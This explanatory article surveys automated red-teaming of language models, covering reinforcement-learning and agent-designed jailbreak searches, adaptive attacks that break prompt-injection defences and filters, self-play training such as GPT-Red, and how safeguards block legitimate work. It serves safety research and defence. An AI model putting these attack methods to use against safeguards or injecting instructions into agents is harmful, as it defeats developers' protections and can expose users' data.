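The researchers also warn of an "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at undermining the safeguards of other models. Safeguards can still hold, since the attackers that succeeded so often against DeepSeek-V3 almost always failed against Claude 4 Sonnet. In a small test, a simple defence also worked. The team added a fixed instruction to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had turned towards harm. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, five of 900 prompts drew a maximum-harm reply. The team did not measure how many ordinary requests the instruction would block.

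### Training before the attack

An attacker can also improve by updating its model's weights. LeakAgent did this before the attack, with a graded reward for partial leaks. Even a graded reward may stay at zero for requests that the target almost always refuses. The usual algorithm has the attacker model write a group of prompts for one goal and makes those that score above the group's average more likely, so it can't learn when every prompt scores zero.

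In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) train an attacker against a series of versions of the target, starting with one altered to rarely refuse and ending with the original. Training moves to the next version whenever the group's average score reaches a set threshold. Preparing these versions requires access to the target's weights.

The team compared this curriculum with direct training on the original target and with an earlier method that uses a substitute reward, which estimates how likely the original target would have been to give the replies that an easier version gave. The final tests all used the original target. When the researchers trained a separate attacker model for each goal, the curriculum had the highest average success in all 12 combinations of goal and target. Its success rate for a single attempt ranged from below 1%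 to 61%, while each of the other methods exceeded 1% in only one combination. The goals were unusually hard because the team had picked ones for which thousands of earlier attempts had failed.

The order changed when one attacker model trained on eight goals at once and then attempted 39 new ones:

| Target | Direct training | Substitute reward | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
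| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

A mixture of easy and hard goals may act as a curriculum, because an attacker model that learns on the easy goals can go on to the hard ones. That would explain why direct training did so well on gpt-oss-120b. A separate curriculum seems most useful when every goal is hard.

### Training during the attack

Red-TTT, published in October 2026, keeps training its attacker model while it pursues each goal, whereas a model trained only in advance stops learning when the attack begins. It divides a budget of 120 prompts into rounds. After each round, it scores the replies and updates an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to the attacker model, once. It resets the adapter before the next goal, so nothing learned on one goal affects another.

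The reward combines the HarmBench classifier's confidence with a StrongREJECT score that measures partial progress and counts for less if the prompt has drifted off topic. A small third term rewards replies that engage with the request at all.

An attack succeeds if any one of its prompts works, so the average quality of the prompts is a poor guide. Suppose one attacker model writes 120 prompts that each draw half an answer, and another writes 119 that draw refusals and one that succeeds. The first may have the higher average score, but only the second achieves the goal. Hu and colleagues therefore weight each prompt i in a training set of n prompts by

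wᵢ = e^(βrᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βrⱼ),  Aᵢ = wᵢ − 1/n

where r is the reward and A determines how far the update raises or lowers the prompt's probability. The setting β grows from round to round, which concentrates the update on the best prompts. The next table applies this rule and the usual one, (reward − average) / standard deviation, to four invented rewards.

| Reward | Usual rule | Red-TTT, β = 0.25 | Red-TTT, β = 2 |
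|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| 0 | −0.96 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| 2 | +0.58 | +0.04 | −0.13 |
| 3 | +1.35 | +0.12 | +0.63 |

With β at 2, the update makes the second-best prompt less likely, even though its reward is above average. Red-TTT also keeps winning prompts from earlier rounds in the training set, so a rare good prompt continues to influence the updates.

The team ran Red-TTT with three kinds of attacker, all based on the same seven-billion-parameter model. One had plain instructions, one followed a hand-designed rewriting procedure called ReNeLLM, and one, Jailbreak-R1, had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows their average success across four targets: Llama-3-8B, gpt-oss-20b, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

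| Attacker | One prompt | 120 prompts, fixed weights | 120 prompts, Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 5.5% | 38.1% | 57.3% |
| ReNeLLM | 10.0% | 68.3% | 80.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 10.1% | 61.4% | 79.0% |
| Average | 8.5% | 55.9% | 72.4% |

The comparison with fixed weights holds the attacker model, the target and the number of prompts constant, so it isolates the effect of learning better than most studies of new attacks do. Learning during the attack added 16.5 points on average, and between 9 and 23 in each of the 12 combinations. Trying 120 prompts instead of one added 47 points. ReNeLLM with fixed weights also beat Red-TTT with plain instructions, which means a good human design helped more than learning did.

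For plain instructions against Llama-3-8B, the fixed attacker needed about 17 times as many prompts to match Red-TTT. Hu and colleagues don't claim that this ratio holds elsewhere. Their budget leaves out the computing needed for the updates, and Red-TTT requires access to the attacker model's weights.

In the same setting, Red-TTT's 66% success rate depended on several design choices. It fell to 50% with the usual weighting rule, to 49% with fixed weights, and to 46% without the earlier winners. Removing HarmBench's classifier from the reward also reduced it to 46%. Because this classifier also helped decide what counted as a success, the search may partly have learned to satisfy that classifier. Red-TTT stayed ahead when Hu and colleagues had a Gemini model rescore the replies under two other sets of criteria.

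With the same budget, PAIR and TAP averaged only about 14% and 15% in this study. In some combinations they did worse than a single prompt from the same attacker, so these results probably reflect the small attacker model or how the team ran the two methods.

### Agents that write the attack program

An agent can also redesign the search. Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRed*, search over complete attack systems. Each system is a program that decides which models to call, how to use the target's replies and the judge's scores, and when to stop. A language model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, reads an archive of earlier systems with their success rates and writes several new ones in each generation. The selection rule is

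next system = the candidate with the highest success rate on a small set of goals

The winner then takes a full test and joins the archive.

AgenticRed's systems succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests to Llama-2-7B, 98% to Llama-3-8B and 100% to Qwen3-8B. The best hand-designed methods tested reached 60%, 88% and 83%. However, the two Llama models' replies averaged only 0.58 and 0.59 on StrongREJECT, so many of the successes were probably incomplete answers. Five people also checked 200 replies, and HarmBench's classifier accepted a quarter of those the majority rejected.

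AgenticRed's success depended on a capable designer model and a good human design to start from. It could not match its best results when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 as the designer. The search stopped improving after the second generation when the team removed the stronger of the two hand-designed systems from the starting archive. With a weaker attacker model, AgenticRed still beat the hand-designed methods.

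Systems developed on open models also succeeded, without further changes, on 100% of requests to GPT-5.1, 88% to GPT-5.2 and 60% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the paper gives both 48% and 44%. For X-Teaming, a hand-designed system, it quotes 95.5% on GPT-5.1, 75.5% on GPT-5.2, 67.9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 47.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The X-Teaming figures come from another paper, so the budgets may differ, but the comparison offers little evidence that an automatically designed system is much better than a good hand-designed one.

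Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, have a coding agent edit one attack program repeatedly. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, reads detailed results from the last cycle, guesses why the score changed and edits the program. A test program that the agent must not alter runs the new version for five minutes and calculates

S = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + categories covered + targets covered)

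The agent keeps the edit if S is higher than in the previous cycle and otherwise undoes it. As published, this rule can replace a program with a lower-scoring one. If a program scores 0.70 and a bad edit scores 0.50, the agent undoes the edit. The next edit needs only to beat 0.50, so the agent would keep a version that scores 0.60.

To measure what the freedom to write code contributes, the team limited the agent's edits in three ways, with the same agent, starting program and 30 cycles against GPT-4.1:

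| What the agent could change | Average success, cycles 18–30 | Best cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings | 46% | 55% |
| Settings and written techniques | 64% | 83% |
| Any part of the program | 79% | 85% |

The agent with full access to the code kept success high more consistently, but its best program scored only two points above the best from an agent limited to written techniques. With one target and apparently one run per row, that difference could easily be chance.

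The team also collected 200 successful prompts from a run against four mid-range models. On five models that the search had not used, these prompts succeeded 40% of the time, 17 points more than the best existing collection. Much of the lead comes from GPT-4.1 mini, which is closely related to two models used in the search. Without it, the new prompts average 28% and the best existing collection 19.5%. Several of the existing collections consist of plain harmful requests, and the team did not adapt any of them to the targets, so the comparison does not test AutoRISE against a rival search. On GPT-5.2, the 200 prompts succeeded 3% of the time.

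This run and a second one against two harder models together cost $116 and took about 15 hours. Scoring the replies with three judge models made up more than half of each run's cost.

### A library of reusable skills

Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakSkill*, store attack methods as separate *skills*, files of instructions that explain when a method applies and how to carry it out. An agent can then replace or improve one method without rewriting the rest of the program. The starting library has 16 skills drawn from published work. For a request in risk category r, the program tries the unused skill j with the highest value of

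average score of j in r + 0.45 × √(ln N_r / n_{j,r})

where N_r counts all earlier attempts in the category and n_{j,r} counts those that used skill j. The rule works like the one in *Just Ask* and carries experience from one request to the next, which PAIR and TAP do not.

This rule succeeded on 72.0% of AdvBench requests and 68.1% of HarmBench requests across eight targets, with at most ten queries per request. Choosing from the same skills at random, with the same query budget, succeeded on 63.9% and 60.7%, so the rule added about eight points. TAP succeeded on 70.9% and 54.6%.

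In a second stage, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 studies the failures in each category and writes new skills by revising, combining or inventing methods. It keeps any skill that solves at least one request left over from the first stage. On five targets, average success rose by 17.5 points on AdvBench and 13.4 on HarmBench. But the second stage allows up to 20 extra attempts, so these gains combine the new skills with a larger budget. The other methods also improved when Wen and colleagues raised their limit from ten queries to 30. These are averages over the same five targets:

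| Method | AdvBench, 10 → 30 queries | HarmBench, 10 → 30 queries |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 33.2% → 46.5% | 33.2% → 43.5% |
| TAP | 62.8% → 75.1% | 39.8% → 51.1% |
| ReNeLLM | 41.1% → 57.5% | 45.7% → 63.5% |
| JailbreakSkill | 56.7% → 74.2% | 54.5% → 67.9% |

TAP gained about 12 and 11 points and ReNeLLM about 16 and 18, although neither writes new skills. The extra attempts could therefore account for most of JailbreakSkill's average gain. The clearest exception is GPT-5.4 on AdvBench, where JailbreakSkill rose from 13.9% to 62.5% and none of these other methods gained more than about 16 points.

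The target model can matter far more than the method. With ten queries and the same starting skills, JailbreakSkill succeeded on 96.9% of AdvBench requests against GPT-4.1 and 13.9% against GPT-5.4.

Some of the new skills also worked on models other than those the agent had developed them for. The team tested seven skills by writing one prompt per skill for each new request and sending each prompt to several models. Average success was 36.2% on the original models, 40.6% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 25.6% on GLM 5.2.

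### Diversity as a separate aim

A search that maximises success can keep finding the same fault, as Perez and colleagues' attacker model did in 2022. A developer who wants to find many faults needs to measure variety separately.

Most teams measure the variety of prompts by comparing their embeddings. Rahman and colleagues average the dissimilarity over all pairs, so a higher score means more variety. X-Teaming's plans scored 0.702 and ActorAttack's 0.278. The gap was smaller for the messages, 0.466 to 0.288, which suggests that quite different plans can lead to similar messages.

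AutoRISE includes the same kind of diversity measure in its score and adds *novelty*, the share of prompts that don't closely resemble any from the previous three cycles. Success has six times the weight of either diversity or novelty, so a gain of less than two percentage points in success offsets a 0.1 drop in diversity. A technique unused for three cycles can count as novel again.

Yuan and colleagues tested a version of AgenticRed that selects for novelty alone. It scores each system by the average novelty of its successful prompts, where a prompt's novelty is its average distance from the most similar earlier successes. Successful prompts became more varied with each generation. But a system with one very unusual success can outscore one with 50 fairly unusual successes, because the score is an average.

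Prompts worded very differently may still exploit the same weakness. In AutoRISE's run against the two harder models, two techniques accounted for 97% of the successful prompts, even though the score rewarded diversity and novelty. AgenticRed's designs for attacking Llama-2-7B also relied on the same few ideas in at least eight of ten generations. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the designer model's training on published research, which leads it back to known methods.

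Wen and colleagues looked instead at which requests each skill could solve. On HarmBench, an average of 10.8 of the 16 starting skills solved at least one request that no other skill did, and on AdvBench the average was 7.1. This is closer to what a developer needs, because a skill with a low success rate may still expose a fault that the others miss. Each skill had only one attempt per request, so some of these unique successes may be luck. Repeating the test would show which are reliable.

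## Search as a test of defences and as training material, 2025 to 2026

A developer can test a defence by replaying prompts that worked on earlier models and counting how many still work. The test takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but a low count may only show that the defence blocks those particular prompts.

A model with no added defence can pass a test that uses only a fixed attack. Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent reads emails and other material that may contain prompt injections. AgentDojo's standard injection, a fixed template, never succeeded, but a search that wrote new injections succeeded in 75% of scenarios, with a median of 58 queries per success. A developer who had added a useless defence to this model and tested it with the template would have reported an attack success rate of 0%.

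Developers also tend to test a defence on the same known attacks they used to build it. Suppose the library collects 200 questions that once made its reading assistant name the murderer, and trains the assistant to decline them. The assistant may then decline all 200 when tested, but an attacker can write a new question. Running a published program such as GCG or TAP is also a weak test if nobody has tuned it to the defence or given it a large budget.

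Years ago, variants of simple, known attacks kept breaking published defences for image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are tested less well than image-classifier defences were a decade earlier.

### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues tested three defences that add protective instructions, three that train the model on examples of attacks, four that filter inputs or outputs, and two that rely on a check the attacker isn't supposed to know about. For each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They used a search guided by a language model on eight defences and reinforcement learning on the other four, and they also used gradient search on one of those four.

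In the reinforcement learning attack, the attacker model made five attempts per session and received the reply and a score after each one. The team ran 32 sessions per case and trained the attacker model on the results. The guided search could send up to 800 queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new candidates at a time after being shown a selection of earlier attempts with their results and scores.

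The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 2% of the time against one model trained to resist prompt injection, while the adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Adaptive attacks also succeeded against every filter tested. The team checked the successes by hand, so errors by the judge should not explain them. The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the team tested each defence with the test its original paper had chosen.

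In the AgentDojo tests, one defence based on protective instructions cut the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. This contradicts the team's conclusion that such instructions add no robustness, though the conclusion holds for the other three models. With 80 scenarios per test, sampling error is unlikely to explain a drop that large, but results also vary between runs of the search. The team expects a larger budget to raise the success rate on GPT-5 Mini.

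The team also left out defences that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted material. The attack would have failed against them in most of the chosen scenarios, because an injection can't change a plan the agent has already made. These defences only suit tasks whose steps don't depend on what the agent reads.

A defence can also make a product less useful. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39% under two of the filters and to 59% under a third. It barely changed under the fourth.

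### The human competition

More than 500 people entered the team's online competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges. Participants wrote injections, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and earned more points for shorter successful prompts. Nasr and colleagues report that people beat every challenge.

The competition and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common:

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
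|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries | 69% |

The search also beat the other two people who attempted all 29 scenarios. For the human score of 100%, a scenario counted as broken if anyone succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one. The search had a single run, so much of the human advantage may come from having many independent attackers. Most individual submissions failed, and against GPT-5 at most 2.4% succeeded in any published challenge.

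In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova proposes using automated attacks to cover known risks at scale while human testers explore new ones. The competition's results support using both, since neither the search nor any one person found everything.

### Whether it helps to raise the attacker's cost

Nasr and colleagues allow the attacker plenty of computing power, but developers often aim for less than stopping such an attacker. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July 2026, OpenAI accepts that any model probably has some *universal jailbreaks*, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. The company tries to make them slow and expensive to find.

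OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. The company says the attacker's effort grows exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak.

A defence that blocks only some attempts may still stop a long attack, depending on what happens after a failure. Suppose an attack needs 50 exchanges and each attempt at an exchange has a 50% chance of getting through. If a single failure ends the attack, the chance of finishing is 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. If the attacker can retry each exchange, the whole attack takes about 100 attempts on average. Banning accounts after repeated violations, which OpenAI says it may do, moves the attacker closer to the first case. A universal jailbreak largely removes the obstacle, because the attacker can search for it once and then reuse it.

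Nasr and colleagues also found that successful searches in AgentDojo took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the combination of model and defence. A program can easily send that many, but an operator who suspends an account after ten suspicious messages could still stop some searches, unless the attacker can open new accounts freely or practise on a private copy of the system.

Making attacks harder helps most where harm requires a long series of successes and the operator can respond to failures. It helps much less against prompt injection, where a single success may be enough to send a private file to a stranger.

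### Training against an attacker that learns

The three defences trained on fixed sets of attacks all failed against new ones. Nasr and colleagues note that the same happened with image classifiers, where meaningful robustness came only from generating fresh attacks inside the training loop, and covered only the kinds of attack used there. If θ stands for the model's weights and the loss is high when the model fails, the aim of such training is to

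find θ that minimises the average over tasks of max over P of Loss(θ; task, P)

The inner maximum is the worst prompt P for the current model. Training on old prompts replaces this maximum with a fixed list. *Self-play* approximates it by training an attacker model alongside the defender, so each has to adapt to the other.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used one model as both attacker and defender. In their method, Self-RedTeam, the model first acts as the attacker and rewrites a harmful or harmless request. It then answers the rewritten request as the defender, without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A judge model decides whether the request and the reply were harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.

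The defender gains points for a harmless reply and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses them for doing the opposite. The attacker's score in this game is the defender's with the sign reversed. If each part is worth one point, the scores are:

| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
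| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The attacker therefore does better when it tricks the defender into refusing a harmless request, which discourages the defender from refusing everything. One drawback is that a safe and informative answer to a harmful request earns no more than a needless refusal. Both roles also earn points for using the right format, and the attacker earns points for not changing whether a request is harmful.

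Liu and colleagues also prove that, in a simpler version of the game, the defender's replies are safe at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero. A defender can then guarantee at least zero by refusing everything, so its equilibrium score can't be negative. If some prompt produced a negative score, the attacker would switch to that prompt, and the two sides would not be at equilibrium. Every reply at equilibrium therefore scores at least zero, which the proof counts as safe.

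The guarantee depends on the judge scoring replies correctly and on training reaching an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues admit may be hard. They also trained on a game that scores refusals differently from the one in the proof. The theorem is therefore a reason to try self-play, but it doesn't show that the guarantee holds for the resulting model.

In experiments, self-play produced attacks 21.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against an unchanging defender. The defender trained through self-play was also 65.5% more robust on WildJailbreak, a safety benchmark, than one trained on unchanging attacks.

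### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded both for successful attacks and for making them different from earlier ones. In July 2026, the company presented GPT-Red, which applies self-play on a far larger scale, mainly to prompt injection.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a training round as follows:

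1. The program picks a task, a defender model and a place where outside material enters, such as an email or web page. It gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send away simulated private data.
2. The attacker writes an injection, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises it.
3. The attacker submits a final injection. If automatic checks find that it breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not control, it earns no reward.
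4. The defender does its task with the injection in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its task.
6. The training algorithm updates both models.

The defender has to finish its task because an agent could otherwise resist every emailed injection by ignoring all email, which would make it useless as an assistant.

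In smaller controlled experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that defenders became most robust when the attacker was learning too. An attacker trained alone became good at beating its own defender but did worse against others. When there was only one defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the team trained GPT-Red against many. The two projects thus agree that a changing opponent leads to more varied attacks, but they differ in most other ways:

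| | Self-RedTeam | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Prohibited content | Prompt injection |
| Models | One model in both roles | One attacker, many defenders |
| Practice before the final attack | None | Repeated queries to the defender |
| Starting point | Ordinary chat models | GPT-5.5 |
| Availability | Public code | Internal to OpenAI |

GPT-Red also trained, to a lesser extent, on jailbreaks for prohibited content. Its training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented training run devoted to safety.

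OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios recreated from a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025. These scenarios were not part of GPT-Red's training. With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers on 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

Part of the gap comes from practice on the target. GPT-5.5, which lacks GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched the human rate when it wrote a single attack and did much better once it could query GPT-5.1. The paper's wording suggests that the human figure of 13% may be an average over individual attacks. If so, pooling people's attacks could raise it considerably, since in Nasr and colleagues' competition most submissions failed but the participants together broke every defence. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of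 attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

GPT-Red also did well in more realistic tests. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, it matched GPT-5.5 on the easy tasks and kept making progress on the harder ones, where GPT-5.5 stalled. After practising on a simulation, it attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It changed a price, ordered a new product for sale far below cost and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI says that it disclosed the weaknesses and that tests of new safeguards are under way.

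### What a 0.05% failure rate measures

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, then failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. A direct prompt injection is a user message written to override the developer's instructions.

The test environments were new to the model, but the attacker was still GPT-Red, which the model had been trained to resist. The result shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, but it can't show how the model would fare against a person or program that attacks differently and may write prompts the training never covered.

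GPT-5.6 did worse in tests on material withheld from its training. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's indirect injections and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some datasets and all agentic coding, in which a model edits and runs software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in these tests, and 89% in the best case. Grading errors may account for some of the failures. The tests used attacks chosen for their strength, so the gap between these results and the 0.05% shows how much a failure rate depends on the attacks used.

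There is also little sign that the gains spread to prohibited content. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 in a system card test in which attackers adapt and escalate over a conversation, with the product's outer safeguards switched off. OpenAI is still changing the test, so it treats the results as a rough guide, but they are what one would expect from an attacker trained mainly on injections.

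GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the contest, apart from one case that the team attributed to a grading error. This is encouraging, but people wrote that fixed list of attacks for older models. GPT-5.5 had scored 100% on another fixed list, of known injections delivered through connected services, and GPT-Red could still break it.

The 0.05% is also an average per attempt, so 1,000 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success. In the recreated contest, GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. At 4%, 25 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success, though the chance would be lower for most goals if successes cluster on certain tasks.

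A model can also resist attacks by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. OpenAI says it tested for this with tasks designed to reveal needless refusals and that normal capabilities were unaffected, but the announcement gives no figures. The system card has refusal figures for biology, which is a separate matter from injections. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of harmless biology requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but its rate of safe replies to the most severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%.

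### Searches before and after release

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent processor hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A single A100 would take about 80 years to do the same work. Chao and colleagues measured 1.8 hours per GCG run, so that much computing would be enough for nearly 390,000 runs. The company combined optimisation-based search, reinforcement learning and methods that use more computing per attack.

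It measured the best jailbreak by the share of tasks an attacker could complete in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with the safeguards running. This fell from 10.0% to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability.

The 0% applies to one attack that the company already knew about. It shows that the repair worked, but a new search against the repaired system would better test whether similar jailbreaks remain. OpenAI says it will keep running automated searches while the models are in use.

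Four private red-teaming organisations tested OpenAI's safeguards for over a month, using people and automated methods. Unlike ordinary attackers, they could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' decisions during testing. OpenAI says it addressed all their findings before launch.

The UK's AI Security Institute had similar access and could also read the exact wording of the policies. In every round of testing, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it received, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

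The institute had privileged access, so the hours it took are a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need. But they show that a very large automated search had missed something skilled testers could find quickly. This access also made the test more useful to OpenAI, because a safeguard that depends on attackers not knowing its rules may fail once they work them out.

OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but acknowledges that they also interfere with legitimate work. Users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

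### Who should have the attacker

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that malicious actors can't use the abilities it trained into the model. In 2024, OpenAI warned that revealing a little-known jailbreak could speed up misuse, and recommended strict control of access. That argument is stronger for GPT-Red, because anyone who had it could produce new attacks on demand. OpenAI has trained GPT-5.6 against such attacks, but other companies' models haven't had that training, so a leak might harm their users most.

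Liu and colleagues released the code for Self-RedTeam, so other researchers can repeat the training, look for mistakes and apply the method to their own models. Such code is less dangerous than a finished attacker as strong as GPT-Red, because whoever runs it still has to supply a model and the computing power. Nasr and colleagues argue for publishing attacks because attacks expose weak defences, and the same argument favours releasing the code.

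OpenAI published GPT-Red's training method and examples of its attacks, but few outsiders could afford a training run of that size. Most therefore can't readily check the 84% and 0.05% figures or test their own products with an equally strong attacker. OpenAI could let independent evaluators run GPT-Red on OpenAI's servers, under the kind of controlled access it gave the testers of GPT-5.6. The evaluators could then use it to test other companies' models, with those companies' consent, without anyone releasing the weights.
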